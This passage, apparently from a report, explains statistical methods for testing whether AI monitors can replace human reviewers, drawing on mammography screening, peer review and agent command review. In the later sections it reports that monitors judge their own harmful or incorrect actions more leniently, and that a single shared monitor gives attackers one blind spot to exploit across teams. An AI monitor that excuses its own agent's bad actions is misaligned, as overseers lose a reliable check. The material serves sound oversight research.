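### Four reference standards and their biases

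| Reference standard | How a case gets its label | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Harm appears, or doesn't, within a follow-up period | Harm that appears late or goes unnoticed counts as no harm, and blocked actions have no outcome |
| Expert panel | Specialists study the case and vote | The labels inherit the experts' blind spots |
| Seeded cases | The evaluator plants cases of known status | The test covers only problems that the evaluator thought of |
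| Agreement with other reviewers | Most reviewers gave the case that label | Mistakes that most reviewers share count as correct |

Outcomes are closest to what an organisation cares about, but they depend partly on luck. If a reviewer lets an agent delete a folder that happens to have a backup, no harm follows, and the approval counts as correct even if the reviewer didn't know about the backup. Blocked actions are a bigger problem because they have no outcome to judge. Assuming they were all dangerous makes the strictest reviewer look best, and leaving them out gives reviewers no credit for stopping dangerous actions. With agents, the evaluator can often run a blocked command in a disposable copy of the system to see what it does.

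An expert panel can label cases where no later outcome shows which decision was correct. The experts should not see what the human reviewers or the AI monitor decided, because a fluent explanation from the monitor could persuade an expert who would otherwise have disagreed. The evaluator should keep the cases on which the experts disagree, since the human reviewers and the monitor may differ most on those.

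Seeded cases give the most certain labels, provided the evaluator has checked that each planted command would do harm in its setting. These cases measure sensitivity only to the kinds of danger they include. To measure false alarms, the evaluator also needs harmless cases with equally reliable labels.

### When human decisions define the truth

The easiest labels to get are decisions that people have already made. A company could take a year of moderation records, label every post its moderators removed "bad" and every other post "fine", and count how often a monitor's decisions match these labels.

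In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 are bad. Moderators remove 50 of the bad posts and 20 harmless ones. The monitor flags 80 bad posts and 30 harmless ones, including 45 of the bad posts and 5 of the harmless ones that the moderators removed.

| Definition of a bad post | Moderators' sensitivity | Monitor's sensitivity | Moderators' false alarms | Monitor's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
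| Truly bad | 50% | 80% | 20 | 30 |
| Removed by a moderator | 100% | 71% | 0 | 60 |

The moderators get a perfect score however badly they work, because the labels are their own decisions. The 35 bad posts that only the monitor caught count as false alarms, and the 15 harmless posts that only the moderators removed count as misses for the monitor. Under this standard, a monitor can at best tie with the moderators, by making the same decision as them on every post.

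A better method is to have experts check all 130 posts that either side flagged. This gives the right difference in catches, 30 posts, because posts that both sides missed don't affect it. But the experts would find only 85 of the 100 bad posts, so the evaluator would put the sensitivities at 59% and 94%. A relative margin on catches would still work, because the ratio of 80 catches to 50 doesn't depend on the total number of bad posts. For a margin in percentage points, the evaluator would also have to estimate how many bad posts both sides missed, which requires checking posts that neither flagged. A random sample of 2,000 of those 9,870 posts would contain only about three bad ones, so the estimate would be very rough.

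### How follow-up changes the result in Google's mammography study

Breast screening has a similar problem, because a woman usually has a biopsy only if the human readers recall her. If they don't, a cancer that the AI spotted stays unconfirmed until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. An evaluator who counts only the cancers confirmed as a result of the original screening therefore leaves out those that only the AI spotted.

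Kelly and colleagues avoided much of this by following women for 39 months. Britain invites women for screening every three years, so the follow-up extended three months past the next scheduled appointment. Of the 115,973 women in the analysis, 2,001 were diagnosed with cancer in that time.

| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |

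The AI passed the non-inferiority test at the 5-point margin on both measures and was also superior on sensitivity. These rates imply that it caught about 208 more cancers than the first reader and wrongly flagged about 1,000 more women.

Both sensitivities look low because more than half of the cancers came to light only after the original screening:

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI had flagged |
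|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| Total | 2,001 | 54.1% |

Some of the later cancers were probably invisible on the original mammogram, or had not yet formed. They count as misses for both the AI and the people, which narrows the measured gap between the two. If 600 of the later cancers had been impossible to detect, and neither reader had flagged them by chance, the sensitivities on the rest would be about 77% and 62%, a gap of 15 points instead of 10. The 5-point margin would amount to about 7 points on the detectable cancers. A fixed margin is therefore somewhat more lenient when follow-up is long.

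#### Who looks better with short follow-up

The AI had flagged about 282 of the later cancers. If the standard counted only cancers found at the original screening, all 282 would be false alarms. The AI's specificity would hardly change, falling from 94.3% to 94.1%, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer. Its sensitivity would rise to 91.3%, but the cancers that gave it its advantage would no longer count as detections.

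Kelly and colleagues do not separately report the first reader's sensitivity on the 876 cancers found at the original screening, but it can be roughly estimated from the totals. The first reader caught about 874 cancers in all, and the AI caught about 800 of the 876. If fewer than about 74 of the first reader's 874 were among the 1,125 cancers found later, the first reader beat the AI on the original ones. At the rate the first reader flagged healthy women, about 54 of the later cancers would have been flagged by chance. The two were therefore probably close on cancers found at the original screening, and the AI's 10-point lead comes mostly from cancers found later.

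Most of the 282 early flags were more than lucky guesses. The AI flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, so chance would explain only about 64 of the 282. It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged and the correct spot in 58.1%. For cancers found at the next screening, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. But a flag on the wrong spot might not have led doctors to the cancer. If the standard required the right spot, the AI would get credit for only about one in seven of the later cancers.

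#### Missing follow-up

Long follow-up introduces its own biases because some people disappear from the records. The researchers wanted to be confident that women counted as healthy really were, so they replaced most of those who had no later screening with similar women who did. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who could not attend regularly for social or economic reasons. Local databases also lacked some interval cancers, so the researchers added known cases until the rate for each service matched its nationally reported rate. Without this correction, women with unrecorded cancers could have been counted as healthy, and correct AI flags on them treated as false alarms.

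Evaluators often can't wait three years. The same team ran the AI in the background at 12 screening sites in 2023 and 2024 but followed women for only three months. Screening had found all 73 cancers in the analysis. Early results from live use will often have this bias, because the first known outcomes are those that people's own decisions revealed. The same problem arises when a coding agent leaks a password, because the company may not learn of the leak until somebody uses the password months later.

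### When there is no outcome to wait for

Later events won't show whether a summary was clear or a joke was offensive. Researchers who want an AI to label such material usually compare its labels with those of several human annotators. This comparison can easily be unfair to either the AI or the humans.

In a hypothetical example, three annotators and a monitor each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. If the evaluator scores all four against the annotators' majority vote, each annotator matches it 84% of the time and the monitor only 74%. The annotators have an advantage because their own votes count toward the majority. If the evaluator instead scores the monitor against the majority but the annotators against one another, the monitor still gets 74% and the annotators get 68%. The monitor then has the advantage, because a majority vote contains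 fewer random mistakes than one person's answers.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the second kind of unfairness in software engineering research. It reanalysed three sets of human ratings, covering code summaries, notes explaining code changes, and code readability. For a fair baseline, it compared each human rater with the median rating of the others. The best AI judge from each original study scored below this baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

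Testing only on disputed items can also make an AI look better than human raters when it isn't. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo seemed to outperform people at judging the content of code summaries on which the raters disagreed. But when the researchers put a held-out person in the AI's place, that person seemed to outperform the others too. Items count as disputed because the remaining raters gave conflicting answers, so those raters are bound to agree poorly on them. This gives an advantage to anyone whose answers weren't used to select the items.

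### The alternative annotator test

A method that leaves one annotator out can also produce a yes-or-no decision about replacement. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, score that person and the monitor by how closely they match the remaining annotators. For categories, the score is the share of the others who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from the others' ratings.
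2. Calculate the share of items on which the monitor scored at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person scored at least as well as the monitor. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε (epsilon), from the person's share. Use a one-sided test to check whether the monitor's share is significantly above what remains.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the resulting p-values for multiple tests.
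5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators whom the monitor beat in this sense. The monitor passes if the rate is at least one half.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the monitor matches the others better 14 times, the left-out person does so 16 times, and they tie 70 times. The monitor's share is 84% and the person's is 86%. With ε at 0.15, the monitor has to be significantly above 71%. The test uses the difference on each item, which is +1 if the person did better, −1 if the monitor did, and 0 for a tie:

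t = (mean difference − ε) / (standard deviation / √n) = (0.02 − 0.15) / 0.055 = −2.36

This gives a p-value of about 0.010. If ε were 0.10, the p-value would be about 0.075, and the monitor would not win against this person.

The correction in step 4 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. It suits this test because each annotator also helps to judge the others, so the comparisons overlap. With three annotators and a 5% limit, the monitor passes if its second-smallest p-value is at most 0.018, or if all three are at most 0.027. For example, p-values of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.20 would give it two wins out of three, so it would pass.

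#### What the allowance means

Epsilon (ε) is a non-inferiority margin on an unusual scale. With ε at 0.2, a monitor is acceptable even if the items on which it does worse than the person outnumber those on which it does better by up to 20 per hundred. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They justify the higher value for experts by arguing that experts are more reliable and that replacing them saves more money. They also advise a smaller ε when annotators agree poorly.

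For safety work, the first part of that advice is questionable. Organisations tend to use experts where mistakes are serious, so this rule makes the margin widest where a loss of quality could matter most. The paper does list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different value. The choice of ε can determine the result. In the paper's analysis, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

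The test was tried on ten datasets with six language models that are now old, including GPT-4o. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed for features involving colour, but these models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An organisation should therefore test each type of judgement separately.

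#### Uneven labels

When nearly every item has the same label, a monitor can pass by always giving that label. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores and was the only model to do very well on this measure, although its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12 across the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight to correct for this.

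The problem would be worse with agent actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A monitor that approves everything would then score the same as careful reviewers on nearly every item and pass easily.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Large projects often spread the work among hundreds of people who label a few items each, or don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such data. All three creators of the earlier test also worked on this one.

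The new test measures how much agreement changes when the monitor replaces one member of a human panel. The evaluator starts with items that each have at least three human labels and draws a random sample in which an item can appear more than once. For each sampled item, the evaluator draws three human labels to form a panel, then makes a copy in which the monitor's label replaces one of the three at random. The evaluator then calculates agreement within the all-human panels (R_H) and within the mixed panels (R_M).

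The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Using this score makes it harder to pass the test by always giving the most common label.

The margin is 10% of human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − R_H). Researchers repeat the whole draw several hundred times and calculate R_M − R_H + margin each time. The monitor passes if the fifth percentile of these values is above zero. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and researchers need good evidence that agreement in the mixed panels is above 0.56.

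Allowing a 10% loss for the panel allows a larger loss for the monitor itself, because the monitor belongs to only two of the three pairs in a panel of three. If the monitor uses each label about as often as people do, its disagreement with a person can be up to 15% greater than the disagreement between two people. The test also replaces only one label in three, so it doesn't measure what an organisation loses if it then uses the monitor alone and panel members can no longer correct one another.

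#### Results

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, monitors that made fewer mistakes than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and monitors that made more mistakes passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the better monitors still passed 88% of the time. When both tests wrongly passed monitors at the same rate, the new test passed more of the better monitors than the alternative annotator test did.

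They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairs passed (35%). When each model used whichever prompting method worked best, 95 passed (47%). The lower figure is the safer guide, because picking the best of up to five methods after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass by luck. A majority vote over three prompts, which an evaluator could choose in advance, produced 83 passes.

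Passing depended more on the task than on the model. With the standard prompt, every model passed at identifying the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was, how severe hate speech was, how well a caption described a photograph, or how lonely a writer seemed. Agreement was higher with the monitor on the panel than without it in 49 of the 71 passes, and slightly lower but within the margin in 12.

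One dataset, made up of small photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and cats, allowed a check against correct answers. People label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when most people are right, but it can't show what happens when most people are wrong.

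#### A margin that grows with disagreement

Scaling the margin to human disagreement makes the test more lenient as people become less reliable. The last column of this table assumes that the monitor uses each label about as often as people do.

| Agreement among people | Margin | Lowest agreement allowed in mixed panels | Lowest agreement allowed between monitor and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.885 |
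| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.045 | −0.09 |

In the last row, the monitor can agree with people less often than it would by chance and still be within the margin. By the same calculation, a monitor that gives random labels is within the margin whenever agreement among people is below about 0.13. Sampling error makes it harder for such a monitor to pass in practice. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random labels never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. They passed in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05.

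The researchers therefore recommend using the AltRA-Test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets, which supply 39 of the 201 pairs, fall below that threshold. A pass on those datasets may mean only that the monitor is about as unhelpful as the people. The alternative annotator test is more cautious here because its recommended margin, ε, is smaller when people disagree. But choosing ε is a matter of judgement, whereas the AltRA-Test margin follows from a formula and is harder to adjust in the monitor's favour.

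### Two-sided tests of equivalence

Both tests are one-sided, so a monitor that raises agreement can pass. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes an equivalence test, called a Statistical Turing Test after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. A language model replaces each person in a group, one at a time, and the average agreement of the altered groups is compared with that of the original group. The model passes if two one-sided tests show that agreement has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin.

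The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on judgements of political statements (p = 0.155). The second result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the model behaved differently from people.

In review work, an equivalence test penalises an AI for being better than people, though equivalence is a sensible aim for researchers who want an AI to reproduce the variety of human opinion. When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to their test and kept the margin the same, the pass rate for monitors that were better than people fell from 98.4% to 3.0%. Testing for equivalence also requires more data. Even with a slightly wider margin and 300 items, monitors exactly as accurate as the simulated people passed only 52% of the time.

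### What agreement cannot establish

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 language models grade 1,994 answers that three trained annotators had also graded. Four of the models agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers say such high agreement could reflect either greater reliability or a tendency to oversimplify difficult judgements.

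Agreement with human reviewers can't separate a monitor that is always correct from one that copies the reviewers' mistakes. If three people are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent mistakes, any two of them agree 82% of the time. A perfect monitor agrees with each person 90% of the time. A monitor that copies their majority vote agrees with each person 91% of the time, so it scores slightly higher despite repeating every mistake the majority makes. Calderon and colleagues prove a related result, that when the labels are categories, the monitor with the highest possible score on their test is the one that always gives the majority's answer.

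Shared mistakes matter most when the majority is often wrong. In one simulation, Omar and colleagues modeled people who tended to make the same mistake as each other on a given item. When the monitor shared this tendency, AltRA-Test still accepted only 2% of monitors that were worse than people. When only the people had it, the test accepted 91% of monitors that were better than people. These results are reassuring, but the simulated people were right often enough that the correct answer was still the most common one.

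A majority of human reviewers can miss most of an agent's dangerous actions. The testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If three such people voted independently on each command, the majority would catch only about 5% of the dangerous ones. A test that scored monitors by how often they agreed with the majority on dangerous commands would give about 95% to a monitor that approved everything and only about 15% to one that caught 89% of them.

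A monitor can also fail the test because it agrees with a minority of annotators who are right. In another simulation, Omar and colleagues divided the annotators into a larger and a smaller group with different views of the correct answer. When the larger group dominated, a monitor that followed the smaller one rarely passed, even if it made fewer random mistakes than the people did. If the smaller group were security specialists who recognised a new kind of attack, a monitor would fail the test because it had also learned to recognise the attack.

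When evaluators know who gave each label, they can run the test separately for each group of raters. Omar and colleagues did this with 123 people's ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the pooled ratings, but only one passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. For review work, dividing raters by expertise may be most useful, but it requires at least three labels per item from the specialists alone.

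If evaluators have only agreement data, they can gather stronger evidence on the cases where the monitor contradicts the majority. They could run a disputed command in a copy of the system, trace a claim to its source, or ask a specialist who hasn't seen either verdict. If the monitor is right in most of these cases, its low agreement is a sign of better review. Evaluators should also check some cases where everyone agreed, because mistakes the monitor shares with human reviewers don't appear among the disagreements.

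## Differences in which cases humans and AI miss

Even with perfect labels, a non-inferiority test on sensitivity compares only how many bad cases people and the AI monitor catch. The monitor can match people on that number and still miss cases they would have caught.

### Overlap between the misses

Suppose a person and a monitor review the same 100 dangerous commands, and each catches 80. The overlap between their errors could take several forms:

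| Relation between the errors | Both catch | Only the person catches | Only the monitor catches | Neither catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| They are independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| They never coincide | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The two are equally sensitive in every row, so with enough cases the monitor would probably pass a non-inferiority test in all three situations.

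If the organisation uses both reviewers and stops every command that either one flags, it misses the same 20 commands as either reviewer alone when their errors coincide, but only 4 when their errors are independent. Replacing the person with the monitor leaves 20 misses in every row. With independent errors, the person would have caught 16 of those 20, while the monitor catches 16 other commands that the person would have missed.

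The effect of switching to a monitor alone also depends on what the organisation used before. If it used a person alone, it has 20 misses before and after. If it used both, its misses rise from 4 to 20, even though the monitor is just as good as the person.

Real errors usually fall somewhere between coinciding and being independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the errors that two AI models share, and it works equally well for a person and a monitor. If their miss rates are p_H and p_M and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

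share missed by both = p_H × p_M + ρ√[p_H(1 − p_H) × p_M(1 − p_M)]

The correlation ρ is 0 when the reviewers' errors are independent and positive when they tend to miss the same cases. In this example, the reviewers share 4 + 16ρ misses, so a correlation of 0.25 doubles the shared misses from 4 to 8. Evaluators already need the counts of human-only and monitor-only catches for the paired variance formula, so they can easily report them.

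*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* gives such counts for women who had already had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. At least one side detected 309 of these cancers on a mammogram. The AI found 271 and the radiologists 243, a net gain of 28 for the AI, but the radiologists found 38 that the AI missed. The results also differed by the type of surgery the women had had for their first cancer:

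| Earlier surgery | Both found | Only the AI found | Only radiologists found | AI total | Radiologists' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-conserving | 108 | 27 | 26 | 135 | 134 |
| Mastectomy | 97 | 39 | 12 | 136 | 109 |

Nearly all of the AI's lead came from women who had had a mastectomy. Among the other women, the AI and the radiologists caught almost the same number of cases, but replacing the radiologists would have meant losing 26 of the 134 cases they caught and gaining 27 different ones. By contrast, replacing Anthropic's testers would mean losing very few cases, since they caught only 6 that the monitor missed, while the monitor caught 800 that they missed.

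An AI can miss cancers that two radiologists independently find suspicious. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used Norwegian records that included 5,977 cancers found at screening. The AI placed 107 of them among the 70% of examinations it scored as least likely to show cancer. For 12 of those 107, both radiologists had independently given a score above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion. If the screening programme had let the AI clear that 70% alone, it would have missed all 107 cancers. The AI also placed 344 of 1,812 interval cancers, which screening had missed, among the 3% of examinations it scored as highest risk.

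Humans and AI may also find different kinds of cases difficult. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI missed 8 of 95 cancers, and 7 of those 8 appeared as a simple mass. Fifteen cancers were missed by at least one human first reader, and only 7 of those were simple masses. Most of the rest appeared as subtler signs, such as asymmetry or distorted tissue. These numbers are small, but an evaluator might use them to decide where to look for cancers that only humans catch.

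### Equal misses with unequal harm

Suppose that 90 of the 100 dangerous commands would each cause $1,000 of damage, and the other 10 would each destroy data worth $500,000.

| Reviewer | Minor commands missed | Severe commands missed | Sensitivity | Cost of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 1 | 80% | $519,000 |
| Monitor | 15 | 5 | 80% | $2,515,000 |

The monitor's misses cost nearly five times as much, although both reviewers miss 20 commands.

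A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, found a milder version of this problem. Among 15,356 women, screening detected 115 cancers. The AI flagged 102 of them and the average radiologist about 87. Splitting the cancers by type shows where the AI did better (the in-situ row follows by subtraction):

| Type of cancer | Cancers | AI found | Average radiologist found |
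|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal-A-like (usually slow-growing) | 59 | 53 | 40 |
| Other invasive cancers | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| In situ | 16 | 14 | 11 |

All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were Luminal-A-like. The AI missed 4 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed about 2. If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, screening would have found 10 additional cancers but missed four or five of those it had detected.

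One way to take severity into account is a weighted endpoint, which counts each case in proportion to the harm it could do. Let w be a case's weight, and let s be +1 if only the monitor caught it, −1 if only people did, and 0 otherwise. Then

weighted difference = Σws / Σw

In the German data, the AI found 13 more Luminal-A-like cancers and 3 more in-situ cancers than the human reviewers, but 1 fewer of the other invasive cancers. The AI therefore stays ahead unless each cancer in that last group is given more than 16 times the weight of each of the others. The last group had only 40 cancers, which is too few to establish how the AI and the reviewers compare on it. The 95% interval runs from the AI being about 16 percentage points worse to about 11 points better.

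Weighting also makes a test less precise, because the result depends heavily on a few cases. If the share of discordant cases is the same at every level of severity, a weighted test is as precise as an unweighted one with (Σw)²/Σw² cases. Suppose a test has 600 dangerous commands, and 30 severe ones have a weight of 20 while the rest have a weight of 1. The test is then as precise as one with 109 equally weighted commands. At 20% discordance, the interval widens from about ±3.6 points to about ±8.4.

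The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the results, for the same reason that the margin should be fixed in advance. Scores from a severity scale cannot always serve as the weights. On Anthropic's 0–10 scale, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, but a source-code leak that scores 10 could easily do a hundred times as much damage.

### Separate tests for the worst cases

With a weighted endpoint, a monitor can make up for missing severe commands by catching more minor ones. If severe commands have a weight of 20 and minor ones a weight of 1, catching twenty more minor commands offsets one severe miss. An organisation that wouldn't accept that trade should test the most severe category separately.

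A separate test of severe commands needs many more cases, because all 627 commands in the earlier sample-size example would have to be severe. If 5% of dangerous commands are severe, an evaluator would have to collect about 12,540 dangerous commands to find 627 severe ones. Deliberately adding severe commands to the test avoids most of this work, but a stricter margin for them would require more than 627.

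Each additional category lowers the chance that a good monitor passes every test, as with separate tests of sensitivity and specificity. A monitor with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only about a 33% chance of passing all five. To raise that to 80%, the evaluator would need about 1,080 dangerous commands in each category, or 5,400 in total.

Few studies are large enough to compare what humans and AI miss within subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included 723 women with cancer, but 25 of its 29 patient and equipment subgroups each had fewer than 300 of these women. On images from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower when the AI replaced the second reader, but this was a difference of only 2 cancers out of 35, with an uncertainty interval from about −14 to 0 points.

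Two cancers could easily be due to chance, especially across 29 subgroups. But the AI's limited training on Siemens images, which made up only 0.9% of its training set, is also a plausible cause. About 16% of the machines in the British screening programme are Siemens, so a larger test on Siemens images would be worthwhile before the programme relied on the AI to read them.

### What different peer reviewers notice

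Overlap is especially important in peer review, where each reviewer chooses what to criticise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from these reviews. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper.

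By that measure GPT-5.2 was superior to even the best human reviewers. But Kim and colleagues also took pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and checked whether both made the same point about the same part of it:

| Reviewers | Pairs that made the same point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | – |
| A human and an AI | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two AIs | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

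A language model did the matching, and the researchers corrected the results for its measured error rates. The AI reviewers repeated one another about six times as often as the human reviewers did.

Replacing one reviewer with an AI therefore increases overlap much less than replacing all three. In a panel of three humans, the average overlap between two reviewers is 3.4%. It rises to about 4.5% with one AI, about 10.4% with two, and 20.9% with three. A journal that successfully tried one AI reviewer alongside two humans would have little evidence about an all-AI panel.

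The three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the targets that the human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. They made 59.2% of the human criticisms that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported. An editor who replaced the whole panel with them would lose about two fifths of these criticisms but gain some new ones. Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews, and 81.8% of those were correct.

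Part of this loss comes from the study's design. Each AI could make at most five criticisms per review, while human reviews averaged 8.8. In a separate test with the newer GPT-5.4, raising the limit from 5 to 15 increased the share of good human criticisms it covered from 27% to 42%. Longer reviews can't fix every weakness, however. The scientists most often complained that the AIs lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal.

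### Many copies of one monitor

Human reviewers for different teams have different experience, but an organisation can run the same AI monitor everywhere. Suppose a new kind of dangerous command reaches 50 teams, each with its own human reviewer. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of missing the command, about 10 teams will miss it, and the number will usually be between 5 and 15.

Suppose instead that all 50 teams use the same monitor, which always gives the same answer to the same command and has a 20% chance of missing this kind. The expected number of misses is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 50. The variance is 50 times as large as with independent misses, which follows from the clustering formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ with m = 50 cases and a correlation of ρ = 1.

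Among 50 independent reviewers, at least one would almost certainly catch the command and could warn the others. If a shared monitor misses it, no team gets a warning, and an attacker who discovers the gap can use it against all of them. However, the monitor's developer can correct a known miss for every team with one update, while retraining 50 people takes much longer.

Giving copies of a model different instructions may do little to change which points they miss. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, gave four sets of instructions to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had the four resulting agents review 72 student data-analysis projects. They compared these reviews with summaries that an instructor had compiled from about five student reviews per project, plus the instructor's own comments. On average, the agents covered between 32% and 36% of the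 points the humans made, and the differences between agents were not statistically significant. All four missed the same 271 human points, many of them about whether the argument made sense or what a statistical result meant.

The agents also found serious problems that the human reviewers missed, such as code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong quantity. The instructions changed which problems each agent emphasised, but every agent was still better at technical checks than at judging the argument.

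A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so a second run can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. When the same model reviewed them in two separate sessions, both sessions found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap between different models was lower but still substantial, at 37% to 46%.

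### Whether models share errors with the models they check

Adding monitors from other developers may not solve the problem, because models from different families can still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Dividing nine by the same clustering factor, about 4.1 here, gives the equivalent of only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Human annotators also shared errors, but much less, with a comparable figure of about 5.8 votes.

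Newer and more accurate models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same developer.

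Errors were much more independent between leading models and weaker open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the most independent group was not the most accurate. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between general language models and models built for judging, so a different type of model may still make many of the same mistakes.

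Making a second monitor more accurate can be more useful than making it more different from the first. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing open-weight models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. In the example of 100 commands, the same drop in correlation would reduce the shared misses from about 10 to 8. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but raising one reviewer's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would reduce them to about 6.

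Errors that a monitor shares with the agent it checks are a more direct danger, because the monitor may approve a bad action for the same reason the agent proposed it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias towards wrong answers from the same model family. It also found that models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their answers were more similar.

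A monitor's judgment can also depend on who appears to have proposed the action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged the same action more leniently when the context implied it was their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions. In both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the agent and its monitor can come from the same developer, so an evaluator should test the monitor on mistakes the agent makes as well as on commands written by people.

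A monitor from another developer is not always better, though. Song found that pairing a review by the model that wrote the material with one by another model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify many of the records for the original model's reviews.

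*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and revised code by GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.5 fixed 3 and broke 13. These reviewers could rewrite the code, whereas a monitor only passes or blocks an action. A weaker outside monitor could still add false alarms while catching little.

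### Keeping people as the tie-break

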